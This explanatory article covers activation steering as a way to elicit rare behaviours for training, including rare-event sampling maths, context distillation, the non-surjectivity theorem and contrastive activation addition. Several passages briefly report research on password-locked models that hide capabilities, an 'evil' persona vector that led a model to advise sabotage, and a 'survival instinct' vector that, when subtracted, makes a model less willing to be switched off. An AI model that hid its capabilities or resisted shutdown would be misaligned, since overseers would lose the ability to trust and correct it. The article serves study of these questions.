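# Activation steering as a way to reach behaviours that prompts rarely produce

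## Why rarely produced behaviours are hard to train, and what steering offers

Activation steering changes what a language model writes by adding a fixed vector, a list of numbers, to the model's internal activations while it generates text. The prompt and the weights, the learned numbers that define the model, stay the same. Researchers first used such interventions mainly to study how models work inside. *From Weights to Activations* (Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026) describes how they have since used them to alter tone, factuality and refusal. Steering might also have a narrower use, though a less settled one, in getting a model to produce a behaviour it almost never produces, so that training has examples to work with.

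### Sampling, examples and rewards

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To generate a response, it scores every token in its vocabulary, converts the scores into probabilities, samples one token, appends it to the text and repeats. The probability of a whole response is the product of its tokens' probabilities. With fixed weights, the model therefore defines a probability distribution over responses to a prompt, which the reinforcement learning literature calls a policy. The base rate of a behaviour is the share of responses that show it when they are sampled without a special prompt or a steering vector.

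Supervised fine-tuning needs a person or some other source to supply examples, each pairing a prompt with a good response. It adjusts the weights to make those responses more probable. Fan (2026), in *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens*, writes this as maximising the sum of the log-probabilities of the example responses.

Reinforcement learning draws its own. For each prompt the training program samples several complete responses, called rollouts, a reward function gives each a number, and an update to the weights makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Left unconstrained, this goes wrong in a predictable way. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out that the policy with the highest expected reward puts all its probability on the single best-scoring text, or on a few that tie. The common recipe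 therefore subtracts a penalty for moving away from the reference policy, the model as it stood before this training began:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)] \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ a response and $r$ the reward. The KL divergence measures how far the new policy $\pi$ has moved from the reference policy (it is zero when the two agree), and $\beta$ sets the price of moving. This objective has an exact optimum:

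$$\pi^*(y\mid x) \;=\; \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)}{Z(x)}$$

In the proof, Fan sets the derivative of the objective to zero, subject to the probabilities summing to one, and finds that the logarithm of $\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is $r/\beta$ plus a constant. Each response's probability is therefore its reference probability multiplied by $\exp(r/\beta)$ and rescaled by $Z$.

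A response with reference probability zero stays at zero whatever its reward. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) also shows that, at the optimum, two responses with equal reward keep the ratio they had in the reference policy, and lowering $\beta$ does not change it. If a frank "I don't know" gets the same reward as a fluent guess, it therefore stays exactly as rare relative to the guess as it was before training.

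### A behaviour that appears once in ten thousand responses

Take a behaviour with a base rate of 0.0001. Let responses that show it earn exactly 1 point more than all others, and set $\beta$ to 0.1. The exponential factor is $e^{10}$, about 22,026. That gives the behaviour a weight of roughly 2.2 against 0.9999 for everything else, and after rescaling the optimum assigns it about 69% of the probability. (With $\beta$ at 1 the factor would be only 2.7, and the optimum would leave the behaviour below three in ten thousand.)

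The objective therefore strongly favours the behaviour, but training gets information about it only from rollouts. At a base rate of 0.01%, the chance that a group of eight rollouts contains the behaviour at least once is $1 - 0.9999^8$, about 0.0008, or one group in 1,250. At a base rate of 10%, the chance is about 57%.

Groups in which the behaviour never appears provide no training signal for it. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a widely used algorithm, depends on differences in reward between the rollouts for one prompt, as *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) notes. If all eight rollouts score the same, the reward contributes no gradient. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioner's account of training runs, reports a reward of exactly 0.000 for 156 steps because the model failed the task on every attempt. In such cases the objective defines a target distribution that the algorithm does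 not reach, and Korbak and colleagues treat the choice of target and whether an algorithm reaches it as separate questions.

If a behaviour appears in one of every 10,000 responses, about 30,000 samples give a 95% chance of catching it at least once, and a training set of a thousand instances takes about ten million. Sampling this much is feasible when responses are short and a program can check them, but much less so when each needs a careful judgement about honesty. *The Coverage Principle* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) defines "coverage" as the probability that a model places on high-quality responses, and proves that good coverage is necessary and sufficient for best-of-N sampling, which draws N responses and keeps the best. For methods such as GRPO, the paper says only that researchers believe some form of coverage is necessary, and that its role is less well understood.

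The most direct measurements come from Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*. They rewarded several of Alibaba's open-weight Qwen models for producing one exact film quotation, with no credit for near misses, and estimated how often the models produced it from 10,000 samples before and after training. In some runs, they first fine-tuned the model on the quotation to raise its starting rate.

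| Model | Starting point | Rate before | Rate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | unmodified | 3.52% | 99.9% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | unmodified | 0.48% | 10.0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | fine-tuned on the quotation first | 14.04% | 98.7% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | unmodified | 0.31% | 0.71% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | fine-tuned on the quotation first | 7.96% | 92.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | unmodified | 0.00% | 0.00% |

Models differ in size and training history as well as base rate, so comparing the paired rows for a single model gives stronger evidence than comparing different models. Both kinds of comparison support the same conclusion. Clay and colleagues call the unmodified 1.7B run a failure, but its rate rose twentyfold, which looks more like slow learning than none. Even its starting rate was nearly fifty times that of the worked example. Reciting a quotation is a toy task, chosen because anyone can count successes exactly.

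The barrier comes from all-or-nothing rewards. When Clay and colleagues scored responses by their edit distance from the quotation, the unmodified 1.7B model reached nearly 50%. On one competition mathematics problem, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct started at 3.92% and reached 10.2% with a reward for the final answer alone, but 92.2% with partial credit for intermediate steps. *RL Grokking Recipe* describes a similar method, which rewards the share of test cases an answer passes, then switches to an all-or-nothing reward once some answers pass every test. However, partial credit helps only if some rollouts partly succeed. For example, a judge can score a half-frank answer above an evasive one only if the model sometimes gives half-frank answers.

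### Context distillation, the usual remedy

Often a prompt makes the behaviour common, and the remaining job is to train the model to behave that way without the prompt. Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, introduced this as context distillation. Their prompt ran to 4,600 words and consisted of fourteen invented conversations with a polite, helpful and accurate assistant. Fine-tuning on the text of the prompt would not have done the same job, and they give a neat illustration of why. A model with the numbers 1 to 63 in its context predicts 64 next, whereas a model fine-tuned on that list picks up the counting pattern but does not expect to see 64 straight away. So they trained a copy of the model to match the predictions that the original made with the prompt in front:

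$$L(\theta) = \mathrm{KL}\big(p_0(X\mid C)\,\|\,p_\theta(X)\big)$$

$C$ is the prompt, $X$ is text from a large corpus, $p_0$ is the original model, and $p_\theta$ is the copy. The name also covers a simpler variant, which samples responses with the prompt present and then fine-tunes the model to give them without it.

The distilled models cut toxic output about as much as the prompted ones, and human raters preferred the prompted version only about 53% of the time. The prompt also raised scores on the harmlessness evaluation, even though none of its conversations showed the assistant resisting a harmful request.

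The loss is lowest when the copy reproduces $p_0(X\mid C)$, so if the best available prompt produces a behaviour in one response in ten thousand, a perfect copy will too. Filtering the prompted responses and training only on the successes helps when the prompted rate is 10%, but at 0.01% it again requires the ten million samples. Askell and colleagues raised a related concern that prompts may only lead a model to imitate some blend of its training text. For example, a model may sound honest but still imply that it can book a flight. They did not test this, and the models they discussed had far less training in following instructions than current ones. Whether prompts can produce a given behaviour in current models has to be measured case by case.

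### Adding a vector to the residual stream

Nearly all large language models are transformers, which process text through a stack of layers. At each token position, a transformer keeps a vector, often several thousand numbers long, called the residual stream. Each layer computes something from this vector and adds the result back to it. After the last layer, the model converts the vector into a score for each possible next token.

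Steering makes one further addition. At a chosen layer, the program that runs the model replaces the residual stream $h$ with

$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

where $v$ is the steering vector and $\alpha$ the steering strength. With three numbers in place of thousands, $h = (2, -1, 0.5)$, $v = (0.1, 0.4, 0)$ and $\alpha = 3$ give $h' = (2.3, 0.2, 0.5)$. All later layers then compute from $h'$. A negative $\alpha$ pushes the other way, and setting it to zero restores the original model exactly. The vector itself usually comes from differences between activations on texts that show the behaviour and texts that show its opposite.

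A modest change in token scores can make a rare behaviour much more likely. Suppose that whether a response becomes a refusal depends on its first token, and that the refusing token has a probability of 0.0001. Raising that token's score by 7, with the other scores unchanged, multiplies its odds by $e^7$, about 1,097, and brings its probability to just under 10%. Eight rollouts would then contain at least one refusal more often than not. Real steering vectors shift many scores at many positions, so this example shows only the scale of change required.

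Steering with a vector relies on the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that concepts such as sentiment or truthfulness correspond to directions in a model's activation space. Ostermann and colleagues need only a weak form of it, in which the correspondence is approximate but stable enough to be useful. They describe fine-tuning as reshaping the landscape of possible behaviours, prompting as changing the starting point, and steering as deflecting the path. They based this comparison on a qualitative reading of earlier work and ran no common benchmark, so it cannot show which method works best.

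Steering might reach behaviours that prompts miss because a prompt can change activations only in ways that some sequence of tokens can, and adding $\alpha v$ does not have this limit. But the resulting activations may be unlike any that ordinary text produces, and the later layers may turn them into nonsense. Whether some strength produces the behaviour without breaking the text has to be tested for each behaviour.

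### Three reasons why a behaviour may be rare

A low base rate does not reveal its cause, and the cause decides whether steering has any prospect of helping.

Steering is most promising when a model can produce a behaviour but tends not to. For example, a model may write good refusals in one setting but almost always comply in another, or it may confidently endorse a claim even though its activations contain evidence that the claim is false. The model already has everything it needs to generate the other response, so steering its activations could plausibly make it do so.

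A different model might misread or ignore the instruction. Ostermann and colleagues note that prompting controls a model indirectly and is sensitive to phrasing and to the order of examples. Steering could help in principle, because it does not depend on the model interpreting a request correctly. But improving the prompt is easier, and comparing steering with only one poorly worded instruction would overstate the benefit of steering, since rewording can achieve the same result.

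The model may also lack the knowledge or skill. In *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, Prakash and Buvanesh (2025) gave Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct the connections of a star-shaped graph, with ten arms and ten nodes along each, and rewarded it for writing out the path from the centre to a named end. The model never sampled a correct path. Its success rate stayed at zero under four reinforcement learning methods, three of them designed for scarce rewards. Two of the methods reward intermediate steps, but they judge a step by whether attempts that continue from it ever succeed, and none did. On a small graph with three arms, where the model started at about 20%, all four methods worked. The model learned the large graph when medium-sized ones, with five arms of five nodes, were mixed in equal proportion into the training data. Adding graphs with only two arms, or with very short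 arms, did not help.

A fixed vector is poorly suited to that job because it adds the same push for every graph, so it cannot contain the path through any particular one. It also cannot supply a fact that the model never learned. At most it might bring out a habit that the model has but seldom uses, such as checking more branches before answering, and the case would then be one of disposition. It can be hard to tell from outside whether a model lacks an ability or seldom uses it. Clay and colleagues trained one model away from the correct answer to their mathematics problem, and its success rate stayed at 0.00% under every reward. With partial credit, though, its average reward climbed to about 0.6, so the model could produce a good part of the working despite its 0.00% success rate.

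Refusal belongs mostly to the first case, since nearly any chat model can write a refusal. Honesty belongs partly to each. A vector might reduce false statements that contradict what the model has learned, but it can't directly reduce those that come from gaps in what it has learned. It could perhaps make an admission of ignorance more likely.

### The order of work

When using steering for training, researchers use the result of each step to decide whether to continue. They first measure how often the behaviour appears under the best prompts they can find, because if a prompt suffices, context distillation is simpler. If none does, they build a vector and compare the steered and prompted models on the same tests. A rise from 30% to 60% shows that steering makes a behaviour the model already produces more frequent. To claim that steering produces a behaviour that prompts rarely produce, they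 need a rise from near zero where serious prompting had failed. They then try the vector on inputs unlike the examples used to build it, and measure how much it reduces capability, safety and text quality. If the steered model still gives enough good responses, they sample from it, discard the failures, and train the unsteered model on the rest. Finally, they measure how often the trained model produces the behaviour without the vector.

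## Testing whether prompts can produce the behaviour

Before building a steering vector, researchers need to know how often the behaviour appears without one. They sample responses to ordinary questions and count those that show the behaviour, then repeat the count with the best prompts they can find. A count of zero is easy to misread, because the behaviour may be too rare to appear in the sample, or a prompt they haven't tried may produce it.

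### Measuring a rate near zero

The base rate depends on which queries the model receives. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) defines the elicitation probability of a query as the chance that one sampled response to it shows the behaviour. The base rate is the average of these chances over a set of queries, and a few queries can account for most of it. If one query in a hundred produces the behaviour half the time and the rest never do, the base rate is 0.5%. Ten samples from each of 30 queries would then miss the behaviour about 74% of the time, because the 30 usually include none of the queries that produce it. One sample from each of 300 queries uses the same number of samples and would miss it about 22% of the time. The counts for each query are also worth keeping, since a query that often produces the behaviour is already a source of training examples.

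If a prompt produces the behaviour at a true rate $p$, the chance that $n$ independent samples contain no success is $(1-p)^n$. For a rate of 1% and 300 samples, this is 0.049. A researcher who sees no success in 300 samples can therefore rule out rates above about 1% with 95% confidence, but not lower rates. In general, the upper limit after $n$ samples with no success is roughly $3/n$. Three successes in 300 samples give a 95% interval of about 0.2% to 2.9%, so a prompt with three successes may have the same true rate as a prompt with none.

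More samples help only up to a point. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) points out that when a behaviour's true probability is far below $1/n$, the share of successes in $n$ samples is almost always zero. A share of zero can't distinguish a probability of one in ten billion from a far smaller one. For training, the range just below 1% matters most. At 1%, collecting a thousand examples takes about 100,000 samples, and about 8% of groups of eight rollouts contain a success. At 0.01%, collecting the same number takes about ten million samples. Zero successes in 300 samples is consistent with both rates, and at 1% plain sampling may be more efficient than steering.

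When a behaviour depends on a single token, such as "Yes" or "No", researchers can read the token's probability directly from the model. They can then detect a prompt that raises the probability from one in a million to one in ten thousand, even though 300 samples would probably contain no successes with or without that prompt. For longer behaviours, a judge, often another language model, has to classify each response. A judge that wrongly accepts 1% of responses will count about three successes in 300 when there are none, so somebody has to read the responses it accepts.

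### Which prompts to try

A system prompt, the block of instructions that precedes a conversation, is the obvious first test. Trying several wordings is better than trying one, because a model may fail to follow an instruction but follow a paraphrase of it. The next test is to put worked examples before the real question, each consisting of a question and an answer that shows the behaviour. Dozens or even hundreds may fit in the prompt, and testing only a handful can lead to a serious underestimate of the effect of a larger number.

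Researchers can also write the first words of the answer and let the model continue. If refusals are rare only because their first token has a probability of 0.0001, they are no longer rare once that token is supplied. When researchers count how often the behaviour appears, they should judge only the text the model adds. If they supply "I'm not sure", the model didn't produce that admission of uncertainty, so the answer shows the wanted behaviour only if the model doesn't go on to guess confidently.

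Finally, a program can search for prompts by proposing changes, scoring the results and keeping the best. *What's the Magic Word?* (2023) found that adding four or fewer well-chosen tokens to a prompt could turn some of the tokens a model ranked as least likely into its most likely next token. Forcing one token is much easier than producing a whole honest answer, but the result means that a behaviour's low base rate is a poor guide to whether a prompt can produce it.

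Finding one success in a search over prompts does not measure how often the behaviour occurs. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) makes this distinction for failures, and it applies to wanted behaviours too. The best prompt should be retested with fresh samples on new questions, because picking the best of many prompts inflates its score. For example, if twenty prompts each have a true rate of 1% and each is tested on 100 samples, there is about a 31% chance that at least one appears to reach 4% or more. The search should also exclude prompts that contain the wanted answer, since a model can copy text that it would hardly ever write on its own.

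### What a failed search shows

Failing to find a prompt that produces a behaviour does not show that no such prompt exists. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are $10^{100}$ possible prompts of twenty tokens, so any search can cover only a tiny fraction of them.

*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024) describes models trained to show certain capabilities only when the prompt contains a password. Someone without the password would have great difficulty finding a prompt that works, and might wrongly conclude that the capability is missing. Fine-tuning on a small number of good demonstrations was often enough to restore it. Reinforcement learning often worked too, but less reliably. Ordinary behaviours aren't deliberately locked behind passwords, and the paper acknowledges that natural failures may differ from these.

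A language model normally gives every token some probability, so any prompt can produce any response, however rarely. The claim that no prompt can produce a behaviour is therefore nearly always false if taken literally. *Taming AI Bots* (2023) treats a well-trained model as able to reach any meaningful sentence with some probability, but notes that the model can reach fewer sentences when time is limited, for instance to a prompt engineer's working day. A useful claim has to name a threshold and a class of prompts, such as "no system prompt under 500 words produces the behaviour more than 1% of the time".

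If researchers can't find a prompt that produces a behaviour, that is reason enough to try steering, because they can't generate training examples with a prompt they can't find. To claim that steering produces behaviours that no prompt can, they would need an argument that covers every possible prompt, and the closest thing to one is a theorem about activations.

### The non-surjectivity theorem

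In *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) consider the function that maps a prompt to the residual stream at a chosen layer and token position. A function is surjective if it reaches every point of its target space. This function cannot be surjective, because prompts are finite strings from a finite vocabulary and so reach only scattered points in a continuous space. Mishra and colleagues ask whether a steered activation can coincide with one of those points.

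They write the steered activation at position $i$ as

$$\tilde r_i = F(\tilde r_{<i}, s_i; \Theta) + \alpha v$$

where $F$ computes the activation from the earlier activations and the current token $s_i$, and $\Theta$ stands for the model's weights. The vector enters at every position, so each steered activation also influences the later ones.

The paper's central theorem covers difference-of-means vectors, which researchers compute by averaging the activations over one set of prompts and subtracting the average over a contrasting set. The theorem applies to any two different prompts. If the model is steered on the first and left unsteered on the second, the steered activation almost surely differs from the unsteered one, whichever positions are compared. "Almost surely" means with probability one over the random draw of the initial weights before training.

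The proof turns the question into one about where a smooth function equals zero. Let $r'_k$ be the unsteered activation on the second prompt, and define

$$g(\Theta) = \lVert r'_k(\Theta) - \tilde r_i(\Theta)\rVert^2$$

The two activations are equal exactly when $g$ is zero. In a transformer with suitable activation functions, such as GELU, the residual stream is a real-analytic function of the weights, meaning it equals its Taylor series near every point. The steering vector is a difference between averages of such functions, so it is also real-analytic, and so is $g$. A real-analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of volume zero. For example, the sine function is zero only at isolated points, and a number drawn at random from an interval has probability zero of being one of them.

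Mishra and colleagues still have to find one setting of the weights at which $g$ is above zero, and they construct one by hand for each case. For instance, they set nearly all the weights to zero when the two positions differ, so that the activation encodes only the token's position and the two sides differ. The constructions require only that each contrasting set contain at least two prompts, with some variety in length and wording. Because there are only countably many prompts, the probability is still zero across all of them together. To cover trained models, they rely on an earlier proof that a finite number of gradient descent steps keeps the unsteered activations of different prompts distinct.

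Even if someone chooses a vector specifically to produce a match, a further theorem shows that the match almost surely disappears at the next token.

### Trying to turn steered activations back into prompts

Mishra and colleagues tested the idea on three small chat models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, the largest with roughly a billion weights. One of their vectors produces an "evil" persona. They added it at each model's middle layer while the model answered ten ordinary questions, on topics such as career advice and privacy. They used a steering strength of 2 for Qwen and 1 for the other two, whose text became incoherent at 2.

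The next test used SipIt, an algorithm that recovers a prompt from its activations. SipIt tries tokens from the vocabulary at the first position until one produces the observed activation, fixes that token, and moves to the second position. On unsteered activations, it recovered the original prompts in all three models. On steered activations, it failed at the first token for every model and prompt because no token produced an activation close to the steered one.

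When forced to accept the nearest token anyway, the algorithm mostly reproduced the original question. The model gave its ordinary answer to this reconstructed question without the vector. In one case, the steered Llama model advised an ambitious employee not to hesitate to sabotage others, while the unsteered model answered the reconstructed question with advice about setting goals and building a network.

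SipIt searches only for prompts of the same length as the original. Adding a system prompt with instructions to adopt an evil persona would make the input longer, so the search doesn't cover it. To allow for longer prompts, Mishra and colleagues ran a second experiment, this time with a vector that controls refusal. Before each test question, they placed 1 to 64 worked examples with answers taken from the steered model. They then measured the distance between the unsteered model's activations with the examples and the steered model's activations without them, over the same question and answer.

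In the Llama model, the distance was smallest with no examples and grew with the number of examples. Yet at 32 and 64 examples, the model behaved more like the steered model. In the other models, the distance rose only slightly. Mishra and colleagues conclude that examples and steering produce similar behaviour in different ways.

### Why the theorem does not settle what prompts can do

According to one of the paper's captions, "steered model behavior is not exhibited by any real prompt". The theorem does not support this if behaviour means what the model writes, because it concerns exact equality between internal states. A tiny random change to the internal state would also break that equality. The paper's first theorem covers randomly drawn vectors with no minimum size, so it applies even to a vector too small to change a single word of any response. Reaching an internal state that no prompt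 produces is therefore not evidence of unusual behaviour.

Different activations can also produce the same text. The experiment with worked examples is some evidence of this, because behaviour converged while activations moved apart. Mishra and colleagues also put a steered response into the prompt and told the small Llama model to copy it. The model reproduced it word for word, but its activations still did not match those produced by steering.

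The persona experiment is another counterexample. *Steer Like the LLM* (Heyman and Vandeputte, 2026) describes how researchers make persona vectors of this kind by comparing activations under prompts that ask for a trait with activations under prompts that suppress it. The vector therefore came from responses in which prompts had already produced the target behaviour, yet the theorem applies to it as much as to any other vector.

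Mishra and colleagues tried some wider searches, including an automatic prompt optimiser and a method that trains artificial tokens, but none reproduced particular steered responses. These were preliminary attempts to recover specific texts, so they are evidence only about the inputs that were tried. The paper leaves open whether a prompt can produce an activation close to a steered one. It also leaves open what happens when activations are rounded to a limited set of values, although SipIt failed in the same way on a model with weights compressed to four bits.

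The theorem does support a narrower warning, central to the paper, that obtaining a behaviour by steering does not show that any prompt would produce it.

### How close prompts come to steering

Small changes to an activation normally lead to small changes in token probabilities, so a prompt that nearly matches a steered state could work as well as one that matches it exactly. Several groups have studied how closely prompting and steering match.

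Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *One Token Can Be Enough*, analyse a single attention head, a component that lets one token position draw information from earlier ones. They show that, with the surrounding activations held fixed, changing an existing token's activation can have exactly the same effect on the head's output as adding a prompt token. This requires that some change to the activation alters how much attention the token receives without altering the information it passes on. If the receiving position's own state changes, the match may fail, but the error is at most proportional to that state's distance from the set of states where the match holds. Longer prompts are generally harder to match. The result does not contradict the theorem, because Zhu and Zhu choose the vector to fit the prompt and compare one head's output, whereas Mishra and colleagues compare the whole residual stream. Zhu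 and Zhu do not claim an equivalence for a full model.

Measurements on whole models suggest that prompting itself acts partly like a steering vector. In *Decomposing how prompting steers behavior*, Cheng and Kriegeskorte (2026) gave three language models and three vision-language models the same inputs under two instructions, then fitted increasingly flexible maps from the activations under the first instruction to those under the second. Adding a fixed vector explained the largest share of the change and substantially shifted the models' answers towards those under the second instruction. They needed an affine map, which can also stretch and mix dimensions, to nearly recover how the second instruction arranged the inputs relative to one another.

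A prompt's effect also varies from token to token. Heyman and Vandeputte measured this in Llama-3.2-3B with a sycophancy prompt and found strong changes at some tokens and almost none at others. A constant steering vector, by contrast, acts with equal strength at every token, which may partly explain why prompting often outperforms ordinary steering in direct comparisons.

Researchers can also turn a prompt's effect into a vector. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) starts from suffixes that a search program had optimised to make Gemma-2-2B answer in German. It averages the activation differences that the suffixes caused across 30 prompts to get a steering vector. This vector produced German answers for 67% of the prompts at a strength of 1 and 80% at a strength of 2. Vectors from the individual suffixes, each used on its own prompt, did so for only 50% and 63%. A plain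 request would normally get German answers, so the experiment shows that prompts and steering can both produce this behaviour, but it doesn't test the limits of either method.

*Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) provides evidence on the other side. Moving activations in a straight line produced probability distributions over outputs far from those of the unsteered model, whereas moving them along the curve where natural activations lie kept the distributions close. Straight-line steering can therefore make outputs unusual, as well as internal states. Those outputs may not be useful, since garbled responses are unusual too.

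### Prompts as evidence, steering as a change of prior

*Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2025) models output probabilities rather than internal states. It treats a language model as if it held a degree of belief in a concept, such as a persona, and updated that belief by Bayes' rule. Under this rule, the odds after seeing evidence equal the prior odds multiplied by how many times more likely the evidence is under the concept than under its alternative. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. In this account, worked examples in a prompt add evidence, and steering changes the prior.

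With $N$ worked examples and steering strength $\alpha$, the log-odds of the target behaviour are

$$\log o = b + k\alpha + \gamma N^{1-\delta}$$

and its probability is $1/(1+e^{-\log o})$. The constant $b$ is the model's starting log-odds, $k$ measures the effect of one unit of steering, and $\gamma$ the weight of the examples. The exponent reflects earlier findings that each further example adds less than the one before. The steering term follows from the linear representation hypothesis, under which a step along a concept's direction adds the same amount to the log-odds whatever the input.

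Because the probability is an S-shaped function of the log-odds, the equation predicts sudden transitions. The behaviour hardly changes at first, then rises steeply around the point where the log-odds cross zero, and finally levels off. The crossing comes at

$$N^* = \left(-\frac{b + k\alpha}{\gamma}\right)^{1/(1-\delta)}$$

Suppose that $b=-8$, $\gamma=1$ and $\delta=0.5$, and compare no steering with a vector that adds 4 to the log-odds:

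| Worked examples | Rate without steering | Rate with steering |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.03% | 1.8% |
| 16 | 1.8% | 50% |
| 36 | 12% | 88% |
| 64 | 50% | 98% |
| 100 | 88% | 99.8% |

In this invented case, steering cuts the number of examples needed for a 50% chance of the behaviour from 64 to 16. Without any examples, steering raises the rate more than fiftyfold, but only to 1.8%.

Bigelow and colleagues tested the equation on five personas that chat models normally reject, including psychopathy, narcissism and moral nihilism. For each persona, they asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct whether various statements were something it would say, and recorded the probabilities of "Yes" and "No". They varied the number of examples up to 128 and the strength of a difference-of-means vector. They fitted the equation to some strengths and tested it on others, where its predictions correlated with the model's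 average behaviour at 0.98. Predicted and observed crossing points correlated at 0.97. The overall fit was similar for Qwen-2.5-7B, Gemma-2-9B and the much larger Llama-3.1-70B, which needed only a few examples.

The equation did not fit at large steering strengths, where the effect of steering broke down and the answers drifted to chance, even with many examples in the prompt. In some models, such as phi-4-mini-instruct, steering had no clear effect. The equation also describes averages over many questions, and the main tests used yes-or-no answers, which are far simpler than a long honest explanation.

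Mishra and colleagues call this account a useful abstraction but deny that prompting and steering are equivalent inside the model. Both positions can be right, because the account concerns output probabilities and the objection concerns internal states. Output probabilities matter more for training data. If the equation held for every behaviour, enough examples could always match the effect of steering, as long as they carried some evidence and fitted into the prompt. Steering would then only reduce the number of examples needed. But Bigelow and colleagues chose tasks on which they expected prompting to reach nearly 100% within 128 examples, so their results can't show whether the same trade-off holds where serious prompting fails, which is the case that matters here.

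Because the transitions are sudden, a researcher testing prompts should keep adding examples until the behaviour appears or the prompt has no room left. In the invented case above, four examples give a rate of about 0.25%, so 300 samples would contain no success nearly half the time. A researcher who saw no success and stopped there would record a failure, although sixty more examples would bring the rate to 50%.

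## Building a steering vector with contrastive activation addition

In 2023, Turner and colleagues introduced activation addition, which builds a steering vector from two prompts. They ran a model on both, subtracted one prompt's activations from the other's at a chosen layer, and added the difference to the model's activations on new text. They tried the method only on GPT-2-XL, a model from 2019. *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (Panickssery, Gabrieli et al., 2023) reports that the method did not work consistently across behaviours or prompts. Contrastive activation addition (CAA) builds the vector from hundreds of prompt pairs instead of one.

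### From answer letters to a vector

CAA starts from multiple-choice questions with two answers, one of which shows the target behaviour. For example, one refusal question asks how to plagiarise an essay without detection. Answer A suggests rewording sentences, and answer B declines to help. The researcher makes two copies of the question and its answers, ending one with "(A)" and the other with "(B)". These form a contrast pair that differs in a single token.

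The model then processes both copies without generating anything, and the program saves the residual stream at the answer letter. The steering vector for layer $L$ is the average difference:

$$v_L = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(p,\,c^+,\,c^-)\in D}\big[a_L(p,c^+) - a_L(p,c^-)\big]$$

Here $D$ is the set of contrast pairs, $p$ is a question with its two answers, $c^+$ is the letter of the answer that shows the behaviour, and $c^-$ is the other letter. The term $a_L(p,c)$ is the activation at layer $L$ when the text ends with letter $c$.

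Panickssery and colleagues did this for seven behaviours in the 7-billion- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Meta's Llama 2 Chat. They used from 290 pairs for corrigibility (accepting correction or change by people) to 1,000 each for hallucination and sycophancy (agreeing with the user at the expense of accuracy). Most of the questions came from Anthropic's existing evaluation sets, but GPT-4 generated those for hallucination and refusal. Computing each vector took about five minutes on one graphics processor because the method needs no gradients.

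### A worked example in three dimensions

Suppose that activations have only three numbers. The first tracks the behaviour, the second tracks whether the last letter was A or B, and the third tracks the topic of the question. Two pairs give these activations:

| | Answer with the behaviour | Opposite answer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pair 1 | A: (3, 1, 2) | B: (−1, −1, 2) | (4, 2, 0) |
| Pair 2 | B: (2, −1, 0) | A: (−2, 1, −1) | (4, −2, 1) |
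| Average | | | (4, 0, 0.5) |

The average keeps the behaviour and cancels the letter, because the behaviour is answer A in one pair and answer B in the other. The 0.5 that remains in the third place is noise from the topic. If the behaviour had been answer A in both pairs, the second difference would have been (4, 2, 1) and the average (4, 2, 0.5), and the vector would also have pushed the model towards saying "A". This is a real risk, because Panickssery and colleagues found that activations always separate by letter.

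Added at a strength of 1, this vector turns an activation of (−1, 1, 3) into (3, 1, 3.5).

Using only pair 1, as activation addition would, gives (4, 2, 0), which still includes the effect of the letter. If the unwanted differences vary independently from pair to pair, averaging reduces them by a factor of the square root of the number of pairs, so 400 pairs leave about a twentieth of the noise in a single pair. Averaging doesn't remove a difference that every pair shares. For example, if the honest answer is always the longer one, the vector will encode length as well as honesty.

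Disagreement between the pairs is also an early warning that the vector may steer poorly. In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) found that steering works better when the pairs' differences point in similar directions. They measured this by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. The two differences in the table have a cosine similarity of about 0.59.

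A steering vector's effect depends on which answers were treated as positive in its data, and its name can suggest the opposite effect. In the CAA paper, adding the "survival instinct" vector makes the model more willing to accept being switched off, and subtracting it makes the model less willing, because the positive answers were the ones that accepted it.

### Choosing the layer, positions and strength

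To choose a layer, Panickssery and colleagues steered at each one in turn, with strengths of 1 and −1, and measured the effect on 50 new questions per behaviour. The effect peaked at or near layer 13 of 32 in the smaller model, and usually at layer 14 or 15 of 40 in the larger one.

Activations in the early layers separated by answer letter but not by behaviour. They began to separate by behaviour about a third of the way through the model, and for refusal this happened abruptly at layer 10 of the smaller model. Steering worked badly at late layers, and the researchers suggest this is because the model has already used the relevant information by then. When they applied the layer-13 vector at other layers, it kept its effect at many of them and was even stronger at some earlier ones, but the effect dropped sharply around layer 17.

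*Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024) also chose layer 13 for Llama-2-7b-Chat, and chose layer 21 for Qwen-1.5-14b-Chat. In both models, the best layer was much the same across many datasets. A new model therefore needs its own sweep, but the same layer may work for a new behaviour in the same model. The CAA sweep used the same strengths at every layer, so it could have missed a layer that works best at a higher or lower strength.

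CAA adds the vector at every token position after the user's prompt, so the model processes the question normally and the vector affects each token of the answer. Activation addition instead adds its vector at the start of the text. Panickssery and colleagues suggest that steering at fewer, better-chosen positions might allow stronger steering before the text deteriorates, but they did not test this.

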